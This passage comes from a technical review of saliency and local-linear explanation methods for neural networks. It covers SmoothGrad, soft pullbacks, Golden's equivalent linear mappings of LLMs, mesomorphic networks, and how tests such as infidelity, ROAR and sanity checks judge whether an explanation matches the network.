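Agarwal and colleagues tested stability on small networks. They compared each test point's explanation with those of ten close neighbours and recorded the largest difference. This difference fell towards zero as they added samples. For SmoothGrad, it levelled off at about 200 samples, sooner and at a lower value than for C-LIME. Part of the fall must come from reduced sampling error, since two runs on the same point would also have converged.

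### Changing the map but not the prediction

An adversary can exploit unstable gradients. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed that a barely perceptible change to an image can give it almost any explanation map. The network's outputs stayed nearly the same, and in the main experiment no image changed class. Earlier work had distorted maps without controlling what they would look like. The result held for six explanation methods, four network designs and two datasets.

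Dombrowski and colleagues explain this through curvature. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it leaves the output unchanged but changes the gradient's direction. In a ReLU network the surface consists of flat pieces joined at creases, where the curvature is infinite.

A two-input version of the ripple, f = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₂), shows the effect. Moving x₂ from 0 to 0.063 barely changes the output but flips the slope for x₂ from 5 to −5. With σ = 0.1, the averaged slope for x₂ is about 0.00002 in size at both points, so the move barely changes the explanation.

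In the experiments, smoothing a manipulated image's explanation brought back the original map. But an attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues found smoothed maps substantially harder to manipulate but not immune, which is expected because the limit is so loose for images.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training makes saliency maps more stable when the input changes, but that the maps can still change even when the prediction stays the same and the logits hardly move.

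### Stable explanations can be wrong

An explanation can be stable without being informative, as it would be if it returned the same map for every image. Smoothing has this problem to a lesser degree. Increasing σ always lowers the limit on how quickly the averaged gradient can change, even if a linear model fits the larger neighbourhood poorly. For example, the averaged slope of x² changes smoothly as the input moves, but at zero it explains none of the output's variation.

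Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied another kind of stability, across networks trained on different data. They trained two ResNet-50s on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps of the same test images. The overlap between the two networks' 500 most important pixels (the number shared divided by the number of distinct pixels) rose from 0.061 for plain gradients to 0.122 for SmoothGrad with 15% noise and 100 samples. Even with smoothing, the networks shared only about 109 of their top 500 pixels.

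Ye and Farnia also proved an upper bound on how much swapping one training example changes the map, and the bound shrinks towards zero as σ grows. Increasing σ also moves the map further from the plain gradient, which they call a loss of fidelity. As with the explanation gap, this is a loss only for someone who cares about very small changes to the input. Agreement between networks isn't always desirable, because accurate maps of two networks that rely on different pixels should differ. They recommend favouring stability when using networks to discover patterns in data, and fidelity when debugging a particular network.

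### Softplus in place of ReLU

It is also possible to smooth without sampling noisy inputs. Dombrowski and colleagues replace every ReLU with the softplus function

softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βz))

which rounds off the bend in the ReLU. A smaller β rounds it more, and they found that a value around 1 works well. The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, so neurons no longer switch abruptly, and the surfaces of equal output have limited curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the direction of the gradient then changes by at most a constant times β for each unit of distance along such a surface.

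For a single neuron, they prove that the gradient of softplus is exactly the ReLU's gradient averaged over logistic noise. The logistic distribution is a bell curve close to the Gaussian, and here its standard deviation is about 1.8/β. For max(0, x) at x = 1 with noise of standard deviation 1, the averaged slope is 0.86 with logistic noise and 0.84 with Gaussian noise.

In deeper networks the match is only approximate. The method computes the exact gradient of a network with the original weights but softplus in place of ReLU. That network's outputs differ from the original's because softplus returns 0.69/β at zero, where ReLU returns 0, and such differences can add up over many layers. Still, the maps were about as hard to manipulate as SmoothGrad's, and each took a single forward and backward pass.

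### Noise on the weights

FusionGrad, which Bykov and colleagues introduced along with NoiseGrad, adds noise to both the input and the weights. It multiplies each weight by a random number with mean 1, computes gradients at several noisy inputs, and repeats this for several sets of altered weights. The average of these gradients estimates the gradient of the mean output of many altered networks on noisy inputs. Bykov and colleagues recommend half the noise level that SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad would each use alone, and found that ten noisy inputs for each of ten sets of weights were enough, which takes 100 backward passes. Zhou and colleagues describe SmoothGrad as smoothing the network as a function of its input, NoiseGrad as smoothing it as a function of its weights, and FusionGrad as doing both.

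Bykov and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten digits placed over photographs. Instability, scored by how much the map changes when the input changes slightly, fell from 0.076 for the plain gradient to 0.059 for SmoothGrad and 0.015 for FusionGrad. Faithfulness, scored by correlating each pixel's importance with the effect of altering it, rose only slightly, from 0.341 to 0.347 and 0.370 respectively, with a standard deviation across images of about 0.15.

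### Soft pullbacks

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) leaves the forward pass unchanged and softens only the backward pass. At a ReLU, ordinary backpropagation multiplies the gradient by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. A soft pullback instead multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, such as Φ(z/τ), where z is the neuron's value before the ReLU and τ controls the softening. Max pooling normally passes the gradient only to the largest value in each patch, and the soft version also passes some to the other values.

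With one hidden layer, this reproduces the averaged gradient derived earlier if τ equals σ‖wⱼ‖ for every neuron j, where ‖wⱼ‖ is the length of the neuron's row of weights. In deeper networks, Satkiewicz and colleagues justify the method as an approximation to an average over nearby inputs, assuming neurons vary independently. They consider this assumption less plausible for the attention layers of transformers, and don't soften those layers.

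A soft pullback in a deep network generally isn't the gradient of any function. The backward pass uses soft switches but sets them using values from a forward pass with hard switches, so the resulting slopes are inconsistent with each other. The theory showing that ḡ is the best linear fit therefore doesn't apply, and the support for the method comes from test scores.

The following scores are averages over 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. Infidelity is the squared difference between the change in output that the map predicts and the actual change. Focus is the share of the map that falls on the right pictures in a mosaic. Maximum sensitivity measures how much the map can change when the input changes slightly.

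| Method | Infidelity (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Focus (higher is better) | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 83.3 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Soft pullback | 6.0 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| SmoothGrad with soft pullbacks | 8.1 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| FusionGrad | 58.5 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
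| FusionGrad with soft pullbacks | 10.1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

A single soft pullback beat SmoothGrad in every column of the results table with a fraction of the computation, and averaging soft pullbacks over noisy inputs made them worse. Across three networks, four kinds of explanation and five measures, replacing gradients with soft pullbacks improved 46 of 60 comparisons and worsened seven, and the rest were inconclusive. The gains were less consistent on the one transformer tested, with 13 improvements in 20 comparisons.

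The large drop in infidelity is hard to interpret. A map of all zeros would score the mean squared change in output, so an infidelity of 6.0 is good only if that mean is well above 6. The plain gradient's infidelity of 83.3 may also be high largely because its slopes are too large overall, and softening would shrink them. The improvement in the faithfulness correlation is better evidence, because rescaling a map doesn't affect the correlation.

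FusionGrad was less stable than SmoothGrad here, whereas Bykov and colleagues found it more stable on digits. The networks and images differed, and the amount of sampling error may have differed too. Sampling error makes the maps of nearby inputs differ even when their exact averages agree.

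## Can a network be rewritten or trained so that its local linear model is exact?

An averaged gradient gives the best linear fit over a Gaussian neighbourhood, but the fit is usually imperfect. Many networks also have a linear form with no error at all:

f(x) = A(x) x

A(x) is a matrix of weights that depends on the input x. For a given x, the matrix is fixed, and multiplying it by x gives the network's output.

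### ReLU networks without constant terms

Each layer of an ordinary network multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds constants called biases. Without the biases, the one-hidden-layer network described earlier becomes f(x) = (vDW) · x, where D records which neurons are on. With more layers, A(x) is a longer product of weight matrices and on/off matrices. A(x) is the ordinary Jacobian, so it also predicts changes correctly until the input enters another linear region.

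*Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues, 2019) removed the biases from networks that clean up noisy photographs. Doubling the input of such a network doubles every neuron's value without changing its sign, so D stays the same and the output doubles. A bias-free network trained on noise levels up to 10, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, still worked well at 90, where the ordinary version failed. Each row of A(x) contains the weights the network uses to average noisy pixels into one clean pixel. The weights spread out in uniform areas, but near an edge they stay on one side of it.

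When a network has biases, the exact form is A(x)x plus a constant that also depends on the input. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, give a small example whose output near the point (1, 4) is exactly 5 − 2x₁. The weight of x₂ is zero because two active paths through the network cancel, one rising with x₂ and the other falling. Lowering x₂ from 4 to 2 switches off the second path, and the output drops from 3 to 2. Lim and colleagues therefore explain predictions with selected paths instead of the full local model.

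### Freezing parts of a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain operations that are not piecewise linear. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, shows that each of them is still an input-dependent factor multiplied by something linear. The method runs the model normally, then computes the Jacobian while treating these factors as constants:

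- Normalisation divides a vector by its typical size. Golden freezes the divisor.
- A gated activation such as Swish computes x · sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Golden freezes the sigmoid.
- Attention adds up information from different tokens (words or pieces of words), using weights that depend on the text. Golden freezes the weights.

The result is one matrix Jᵢ for each token. If xᵢ is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, then

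y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ

where y is the output embedding, from which the model computes its scores for the next token. Like soft pullbacks, the method changes only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same.

The relative error was below 10⁻¹³ for Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), included a compressed 70-billion-parameter model and reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit. The rewriting is an algebraic identity, so the error depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A tiny error therefore confirms that the code is correct, but is no evidence about how the model responds to other inputs.

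The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output, as normalisation shows. Dividing (3, 4) by its root-mean-square size, 3.54, gives (0.85, 1.13). Doubling the input leaves the result unchanged, so the true Jacobian multiplied by the input is zero. The frozen version, which holds the divisor fixed, multiplies both numbers by 0.28. This gives the right output but wrongly predicts that doubling the input doubles it. It also implies that the second number has no effect on the first output, but raising the 4 to 5 lowers that output from 0.85 to 0.73. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) reports that a single normalisation layer is enough to stop a bias-free network's output from scaling with its input.

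### Exact at one input

The function x · sigmoid(x) shows what freezing leaves out. At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88, so the frozen weight is 0.88 and the output is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. The true slope is

sigmoid(x) + x · sigmoid(x) · (1 − sigmoid(x)) = 0.88 + 0.21 = 1.09

The extra 0.21 comes from the gate opening further as x rises. The averaged gradient for σ = 1 is 1.01. The next table uses each weight to predict the change in output when x moves away from 2.

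| New x | Actual change | Frozen weight | Gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.109 | 0.088 | 0.109 | 0.101 |
| 1 | −1.03 | −0.88 | −1.09 | −1.01 |
| 0 | −1.76 | −1.76 | −2.18 | −2.02 |
| −2 | −2.00 | −3.52 | −4.36 | −4.05 |

The gradient is best for a very small change. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses it to find the tokens that most influence a language model's next prediction. The averaged gradient has the smallest mean squared error over Gaussian changes with σ = 1, though not the smallest error for every change. The frozen weight is exact when x drops to zero, because it equals the output divided by x, which is the average slope between 0 and x. For a single gate, it therefore equals the average gradient that Integrated Gradients computes along the path from a baseline of zero. This equality doesn't hold for a whole transformer, where the frozen weights of many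 layers multiply together.

So A(x) is useful for dividing a given output into contributions from each part of the input, with the gates and attention weights fixed at their values for that input. In a forum comment, Golden describes it as capturing exactly how the model computes a representation for a particular input. But the matrix leaves out how the input set the gates and attention weights. If a model answers correctly because it attended to the right word, A(x) shows what that word contributed to the output but not why the model attended to it.

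Reproducing the output is also a weak requirement, because many matrices do it. For any function and any nonzero input, the weights f(x)x/‖x‖² give exactly f(x) when multiplied by x. For example, y = x₁ + 3x₂ equals 14 at (2, 4). The true weights (1, 3) give 14 there, but so do the formula's weights (1.4, 2.8) and the weights (7, 0).

Freezing narrows the choice of local linear model but doesn't determine it. For example, if a = 2 and b = 3, the product ab is 6. Freezing a gives all the credit to b, and freezing b gives it all to a. Llama's gated layers contain such products, and Golden freezes the gate. A different choice would give different matrices with the same tiny error.

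Golden acknowledges that the matrices are accurate only at the input used to compute them and become very different a short distance away. He says this matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, so nobody needs to know about the points in between. That is a fair reason to ignore tiny changes, but replacing one word with another is a large jump that can change gates and attention weights throughout the model.

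Golden also used the matrices to steer text. He computed them at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplied them by the embeddings of unrelated sentences and blended the result into the model's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture meaning. However, exactness can't explain the success of this pilot experiment, because he applied the matrices to inputs for which they are not exact. He also reports only one example for each of three models and doesn't compare the method with simpler ways of steering.

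### Frozen weights as predictors of change

Slopes computed with frozen factors can still predict some large changes better than gradients do. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another. The sentences in each pair differ in who gives and who receives. The study replaced the activation of one model component with its value from the other sentence and recorded how the output changed. It then estimated these changes by multiplying the difference in activation by either the gradient or the slope computed with frozen factors.

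For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the predictions had a correlation of 0.956 with the actual changes with frozen factors, and 0.006 with gradients. Frozen factors did better across eight models, though the gains were smaller for attention layers. The rules used in these tests differ from Golden's for products like ab, where they give each factor half the credit. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the predicted changes may still be the wrong size.

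The test did not include averaged gradients. In a separate experiment on a small model, Jafari and colleagues used both frozen factors and ten-step Integrated Gradients to find the features behind subject-verb agreement. The two sets of features accounted for the model's behaviour about equally well, but frozen factors needed less computation.

Methods that score similarly on such a test can still disagree about which components matter. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared frozen factors with gradients averaged along a path between two prompts, on five models and six tasks. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The sets of components that the two methods selected as most important for a task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either set). With path-averaged gradients alone,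 the overlap between two different tasks was 0.56, so the choice of method affected which components were selected more than the choice of task did.

### Training a network to match its own linear model

Instead of rewriting a finished network, one can build the linear model into a new one. A mesomorphic network, a design for tabular data, uses a neural network to produce a fresh set of weights for each input and then makes a linear prediction with them:

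f(x) = w₀(x) + w₁(x)x₁ + … + wₚ(x)xₚ

The prediction is exactly linear in these weights by construction, but the weights need not describe the effect of changing an input. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of y = x₁ + 3x₂, where the network can output the weights (7, 0) at (2, 4) and still predict y exactly.

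The original design also penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which Hammer and colleagues say makes the problem worse. In their example, the penalty is 7 for (7, 0) and 4 for the true weights, but only 3.5 for (0, 3.5), which is also wrong. In general, the solution with the smallest penalty puts all the weight on the largest input, or on the constant w₀ if every input is smaller than 1.

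Their remedy is a local fidelity penalty. They considered comparing the weights with the network's gradient, but rejected this because gradients can be noisy and the comparison requires differentiating twice. Instead, training works as follows:

1. For a training example x, pick a nearby example x′ with the same class or a similar target value.
2. Create an artificial neighbour at a random point on the line between them: x̃ = x + α(x′ − x), with α drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.
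3. Predict the output at x̃ using the weights for x, and compare it with the network's actual output at x̃, which uses the weights for x̃.
4. Average the squared difference over K such neighbours.

The penalty is therefore

(1/K) Σₖ [f(x̃ₖ) − w₀(x) − w(x) · x̃ₖ]²

Training adds γ times this penalty to the usual loss. The weights (7, 0) from the point (2, 4) still give a prediction of 14 at (2, 5), where the correct output is 17, so that neighbour contributes a squared error of 9.

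This is the same squared error that C-LIME minimises, with a neighbourhood made from real data instead of Gaussian noise. The neighbours are more realistic, but if two inputs are always equal in the data, the penalty is the same whether their weights are (5, −4) or (1, 0). In classification, neighbours also come from the same class, so the penalty barely tests the weights across a decision boundary.

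### Fidelity and accuracy

Hammer and colleagues first trained networks on data from y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise. At one test point, the true slopes were 0.67 and 0.90. The unpenalised network gave weights of about −0.005 and 0.009, and nearly all of its prediction came from the constant. This is expected when both inputs are smaller than 1, because a weight must then be larger than the constant to contribute the same amount. With the penalty, the weights were 0.66 and 0.91. The test error was 0.0118 with the penalty and 0.0115 without it.

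They then used artificial datasets to measure how well each explanation predicts changes in its model's output. On data with abrupt steps, the error was 0.13 with the penalty, 3.95 without it, 3.20 for LIME and 4.38 for SHAP, the method behind KernelSHAP. The comparisons with LIME and SHAP are less informative than the one with the unpenalised network, because LIME and SHAP explained a different network that wasn't trained to be easy to explain. The penalised network had no clear advantage on measures of how well explanations rank the inputs.

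On seven real datasets, the accuracy measure was AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Model | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 0.829 |
| Logistic regression | 0.820 |
| Mesomorphic network with the penalty | 0.818 |
| Mesomorphic network without it | 0.808 |

The penalty improved accuracy on five of the seven datasets. It also typically reduced the error of the local linear predictions to between 1% and 2% of its unpenalised value. Stronger penalties eventually hurt accuracy, and on a dataset with 414 rows and 1,636 features the chosen strength lowered AUROC from 0.787 to 0.752.

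### Explaining a model or replacing it

Training can lower the fidelity penalty by making the weights describe the network better or by making the network more linear between training examples. Either way, the result is a new model, and its weights don't explain a network already in use. Training on noisy inputs has the same limitation, as does removing the biases from a denoising network and retraining it. Golden's method describes the original network, but only at one input at a time.

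One can also train a replacement to imitate an existing model. *Circuit Tracing* does this for language models by replacing their feed-forward layers with more interpretable components trained to approximate the originals. Any difference between the two models' outputs is a measurable error in the explanation. A mesomorphic network could similarly learn from an existing network's outputs instead of the true labels, though its weights would still need testing against the original.

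Someone choosing a model for a new task can use the network that comes with reliable weights, so replacement is not a drawback for them. On these seven datasets, however, logistic regression was about as accurate on average, and its weights are the same for every input.

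## How is it tested whether the local model matches the network?

Researchers test explanations in four main ways. They compare predicted changes in the network's output with actual ones, remove the features that the explanation ranks highest, retrain the network without those features, or scramble the network's weights to see whether the explanation changes. Only the first method tests the explanation's weights as a linear model. The others use the ranking of the features or the appearance of the attribution map.

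### Comparing predicted and actual changes

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced the usual error measure, infidelity. For an explanation with weights w and random changes δ to the input, it is

infidelity = E[(f(x₀ + δ) − f(x₀) − w · δ)²]

Lower is better. If δ is Gaussian noise, splitting the output into its mean, its linear part and the remainder r, as before, gives

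infidelity = σ²‖w − ḡ‖² + (F(x₀) − f(x₀))² + Var r

Only σ²‖w − ḡ‖² depends on the weights, and it is zero when w is the averaged gradient. Together, the other two terms give the lowest infidelity any linear explanation can reach. For max(0, x) at zero with σ = 1, this minimum is 0.25. The plain gradient just to the right of zero is 1, which has an infidelity of 0.5. A weight of 0, which predicts no change, also has an infidelity of 0.5, so the plain gradient is no better over this neighbourhood.

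An infidelity of 0.5 therefore means little without something to compare it with. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, borrows a remedy from weather forecasting, where a skill score compares a forecast's error with that of a simple reference forecast:

skill = 1 − (error of the explanation) / (error of the reference)

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the network, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative score means the reference was better. If the reference always predicts the mean output, the skill of the best linear fit is the local R-squared.

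The local model must also be tested on samples that were not used to fit it. A least-squares fit to 1,000 noisy copies of an image with 268,203 inputs can reproduce all 1,000 outputs exactly, so it can have zero error on those copies and still predict new ones badly. Han and colleagues recommend the usual split into training, validation and test data, and know of no LIME implementation that does this.

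### Errors near the input and far from it

An average over the neighbourhood can hide poor predictions close to the input. Burger showed this with a network trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. He chose 50 points where the network was almost undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each, he drew 3,000 Gaussian perturbations with σ = 1 and fitted a logistic regression to the network's decisions. He then compared the two models' probabilities on 4,500 new perturbations. The baseline for the skill score was a constant prediction, the network's mean probability over the fitting sample.

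| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Mean squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Above 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The local model's error was twice as large near the explained point as over the whole neighbourhood. At the point itself, its probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. Fitting the local model to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference.

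The set-up partly explains the result. The crescents are about three units across, so noise with σ = 1 covers most of the dataset, and the regression mostly fits points far from the one it is meant to explain. The explained points also all lie on the network's decision boundary, which is curved, while the regression's boundary is straight. The pattern could be weaker or even reversed elsewhere. But the experiment shows that a local model can have a skill of 0.74 over a neighbourhood and only 0.26 near its centre.

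The problem is worse for images because nearly all noisy copies lie at almost the same distance from the original. A test with a single σ therefore measures the fit only at that distance. Checking how well the weights predict smaller changes requires separate tests with smaller σ.

### Impossible test inputs

Burger also checked whether the perturbed inputs could occur in reality. He took five numerical features from a US census dataset, including age, working hours and capital gains, and added Gaussian noise scaled to each feature's spread. About 73% of the results broke a physical constraint, usually because a capital gain or loss became negative. Most people report zero for both, and noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three quarters of their samples. The share of impossible results was still about 73% when the noise had the same correlations as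 the data. Resampling real records from among the 150 nearest neighbours produced no violations.

Matching the correlations does help avoid combinations that are possible but unusual. In a dataset of breast tumours, radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. With independent noise, 66% of perturbed radius and perimeter pairs were unusually far from any real tumour, compared with 12% when the noise had the data's correlations. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, both kinds of noise gave about 7%.

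A score computed on unrealistic inputs describes the network's behaviour on those inputs, so a reader who cares about real records needs a score computed on real records. An explanation that uses unrealistic inputs can still be correct, and as Burger says, someone testing a model's robustness may want them.

### Different weights, equal accuracy

In his last experiment, Burger again used census data. He explained 250 predictions of a random forest using LIME's fitting procedure with several ways of sampling neighbours. He tested each fit on the 50 nearest real records not used in that fit. "Top feature changed" compares each fit with the one in the first row.

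| Neighbours used for the fit | Mean squared error | Top feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.0064 | – |
| Real records, drawn again | 0.0064 | 8% |
| Real records, every column shuffled | 0.0066 | 20% |
| LIME's own perturbations | 0.0172 | 90% |

Shuffling each column, which breaks the relationships between features, changed the most important feature in a fifth of cases but hardly affected the error, so a low error does not show that the features are ranked correctly. Even drawing a new sample in the same way changed the top feature in 8% of cases. LIME's own perturbations did much worse, but they differ from the real records in several ways, including their spread, so the experiment doesn't show which difference matters.

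A random forest has no useful gradients, so these results concern linear models fitted to its outputs. They apply to averaged gradients by analogy, because SmoothGrad is equivalent to C-LIME.

### Removing the top-ranked features

A simpler test removes features in order of importance and records how much the output changes. Removing the top-ranked features should change it a lot, and removing the bottom-ranked ones only a little. People also run the test in reverse, starting from a blank or blurred image and adding the top-ranked features first. These tests depend only on the order of the features, so multiplying every weight by ten would leave the score unchanged.

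The result of a removal test depends heavily on how inputs are removed. Take y = x₁ + 3x₂ at the point (10, 1). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 10, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 3. If the test instead adds noise of equal size to one input at a time, x₂ has three times the effect of x₁. The weights (1, 3) are exactly right in both cases, but ranking the inputs by weight gives the wrong order for the test that sets them to zero. Ranking them by weight times the change the test makes to each input would fix this.

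Han and colleagues observed the same thing in trained networks. They used two datasets, one with 2,938 World Health Organization records on life expectancy and 20 features, the other with 9,871 home-equity credit applications and 24 features. For each dataset, they trained one linear or logistic model and three neural networks, and explained predictions for 100 test points in each of three experiments.

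The first experiment tested the theory that each explanation method fits a simple model over its own neighbourhood. It compared seven kinds of explanation computed with standard software against versions computed by directly minimising the loss that the theory assigns to each method. The two versions of each method closely agreed. The methods also fell into two groups, with SmoothGrad and the plain gradient in one, and LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input in the other.

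The next experiment was the model-recovery test described earlier, which gave similar results for the life-expectancy regression and the logistic model of the credit data.

Finally, they perturbed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set these features to zero, the group that includes LIME and Integrated Gradients did best, but when they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The same reversal appeared on both datasets, across models, and when they perturbed the top-ranked features instead.

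A test that perturbs inputs in the same way as an explanation method will favour that method. With infidelity, this advantage is guaranteed. If the test uses Gaussian noise with the same σ as SmoothGrad, no other set of weights can beat the exact averaged gradient, and SmoothGrad can lose only through sampling error. A SmoothGrad win on this test therefore only confirms a mathematical result. The size of the error is still informative, because even the best linear model may fit poorly. A fair comparison requires perturbations that match the question a reader wants answered, such as what happens if a sensor fails or an applicant's income rises.

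### Retraining after removal

Blanking out pixels also creates images unlike any the network has seen, so its accuracy may fall even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

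Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), includes the retraining:

1. Train a network and compute an importance map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

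Removing the pixels that a good map ranks highest makes accuracy fall quickly, or at least faster than removing random pixels does. For SmoothGrad, Hooker and colleagues averaged the maps from 15 noisy copies of each image. The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy after 90% of the pixels were removed from the images in two datasets, one of bird photographs and one of food.

| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
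|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Plain gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

SmoothGrad did worse than a random ranking of pixels and worse than a single gradient. Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest left the bird photographs almost as easy to classify as before. Squaring the gradients before averaging them, or taking their variance as VarGrad does, changed the result from the worst to one of the best.

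Much of SmoothGrad's failure probably comes from how the test treats signs. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, so a strongly negative slope put a pixel at the bottom. Removing the top 90% then leaves the 10% with the most negative slopes, and those pixels may affect the score as much as the most positive ones. Squaring a single gradient, which removes its sign, moved it from worse than random to slightly better, which supports this explanation. But signs can't explain the whole difference, because squaring alone gave much smaller gains than squaring and averaging together. Hooker and colleagues did not settle on a reason, but noted that the two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects.

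### Re-runs of the retraining test

Later work suggests that ROAR gives maps better scores for being blurry. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels without using the network. When they removed half the pixels in each bird photograph at random, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy. When they removed half as a single randomly placed rectangle, accuracy was 28%. At 90% removal, the figures were 62% and 5%. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but it can't recover the bird if the rectangle covers it.

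They then blurred the importance maps from several methods, including SmoothGrad. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, by a standard result in information theory called the data processing inequality. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets. It also improved 78 of 81 scores on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such biases.

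Song and colleagues also give a small example of how a map can score better by containing less information. Suppose images have two pixels and the correct label always equals the first one. Some networks rely on the first pixel and others on the second, and an accurate map shows which. A map that always marks the first pixel as more important contains no information about the network, yet it scores better because removing the first pixel always removes the information about the label.

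*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar effect when it ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. Two methods with smooth maps slightly outperformed the paper's own method, but the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed their maps too.

The success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad may therefore be partly due to the shape of the regions they remove. ROAR also measures which pixels carry information about the label for a newly trained network, and the original network may use different pixels. SmoothGrad's poor score and the good scores of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad do not measure how well the averaged gradient predicts changes in the original network's output.

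### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a minimum requirement, which is that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. They tested this in two ways:

- **Random weights.** They replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back to the input, and compared the map with the original after each step.
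- **Random labels.** They shuffled the training labels and trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Then they compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares a trained network's saliency maps with the maps produced after its weights are randomised. It measures their similarity by correlating the ranks of the pixels, with and without signs, and by two measures of visual structure. Low similarity is a good result because it shows that the maps depend on the weights the network learned. The networks included an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

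Plain gradients passed, and SmoothGrad's maps also changed substantially when the network was trained on random labels. Sarpong and Commey list SmoothGrad as passing both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through each ReLU, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues compare methods like this to edge detectors, which outline objects convincingly without using a trained network.

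With Integrated Gradients, a bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signed rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost immediately. The method multiplies slopes by pixel values, so the bird stays visible even when the slopes are random, and looking at the map would not have revealed the problem.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), a reply to *Sanity Checks*, argues that the outcome of the test depends on the images. If a photograph contains a single object on a plain background, maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it, because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers built images with several objects and trained networks to classify only one of them. On these images, Guided Backpropagation passed the test as well as the plain gradient did.

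SmoothGrad's averaged gradients provably depend on the network's weights in general. Gaussian smoothing never turns two different Lipschitz functions into the same function, so if two such networks have the same averaged gradient at every input, their outputs can differ only by a constant. Two different networks could still have the same map for a particular image.

An averaged gradient would pass these checks even if its σ were badly chosen or it accounted for only 5% of the output's variance, so Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. They also report that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak agreement between popular measures of faithfulness, and that the best method on one measure was often the worst on another. This is less surprising given that the measures test different things.

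### Matching the network or matching the world

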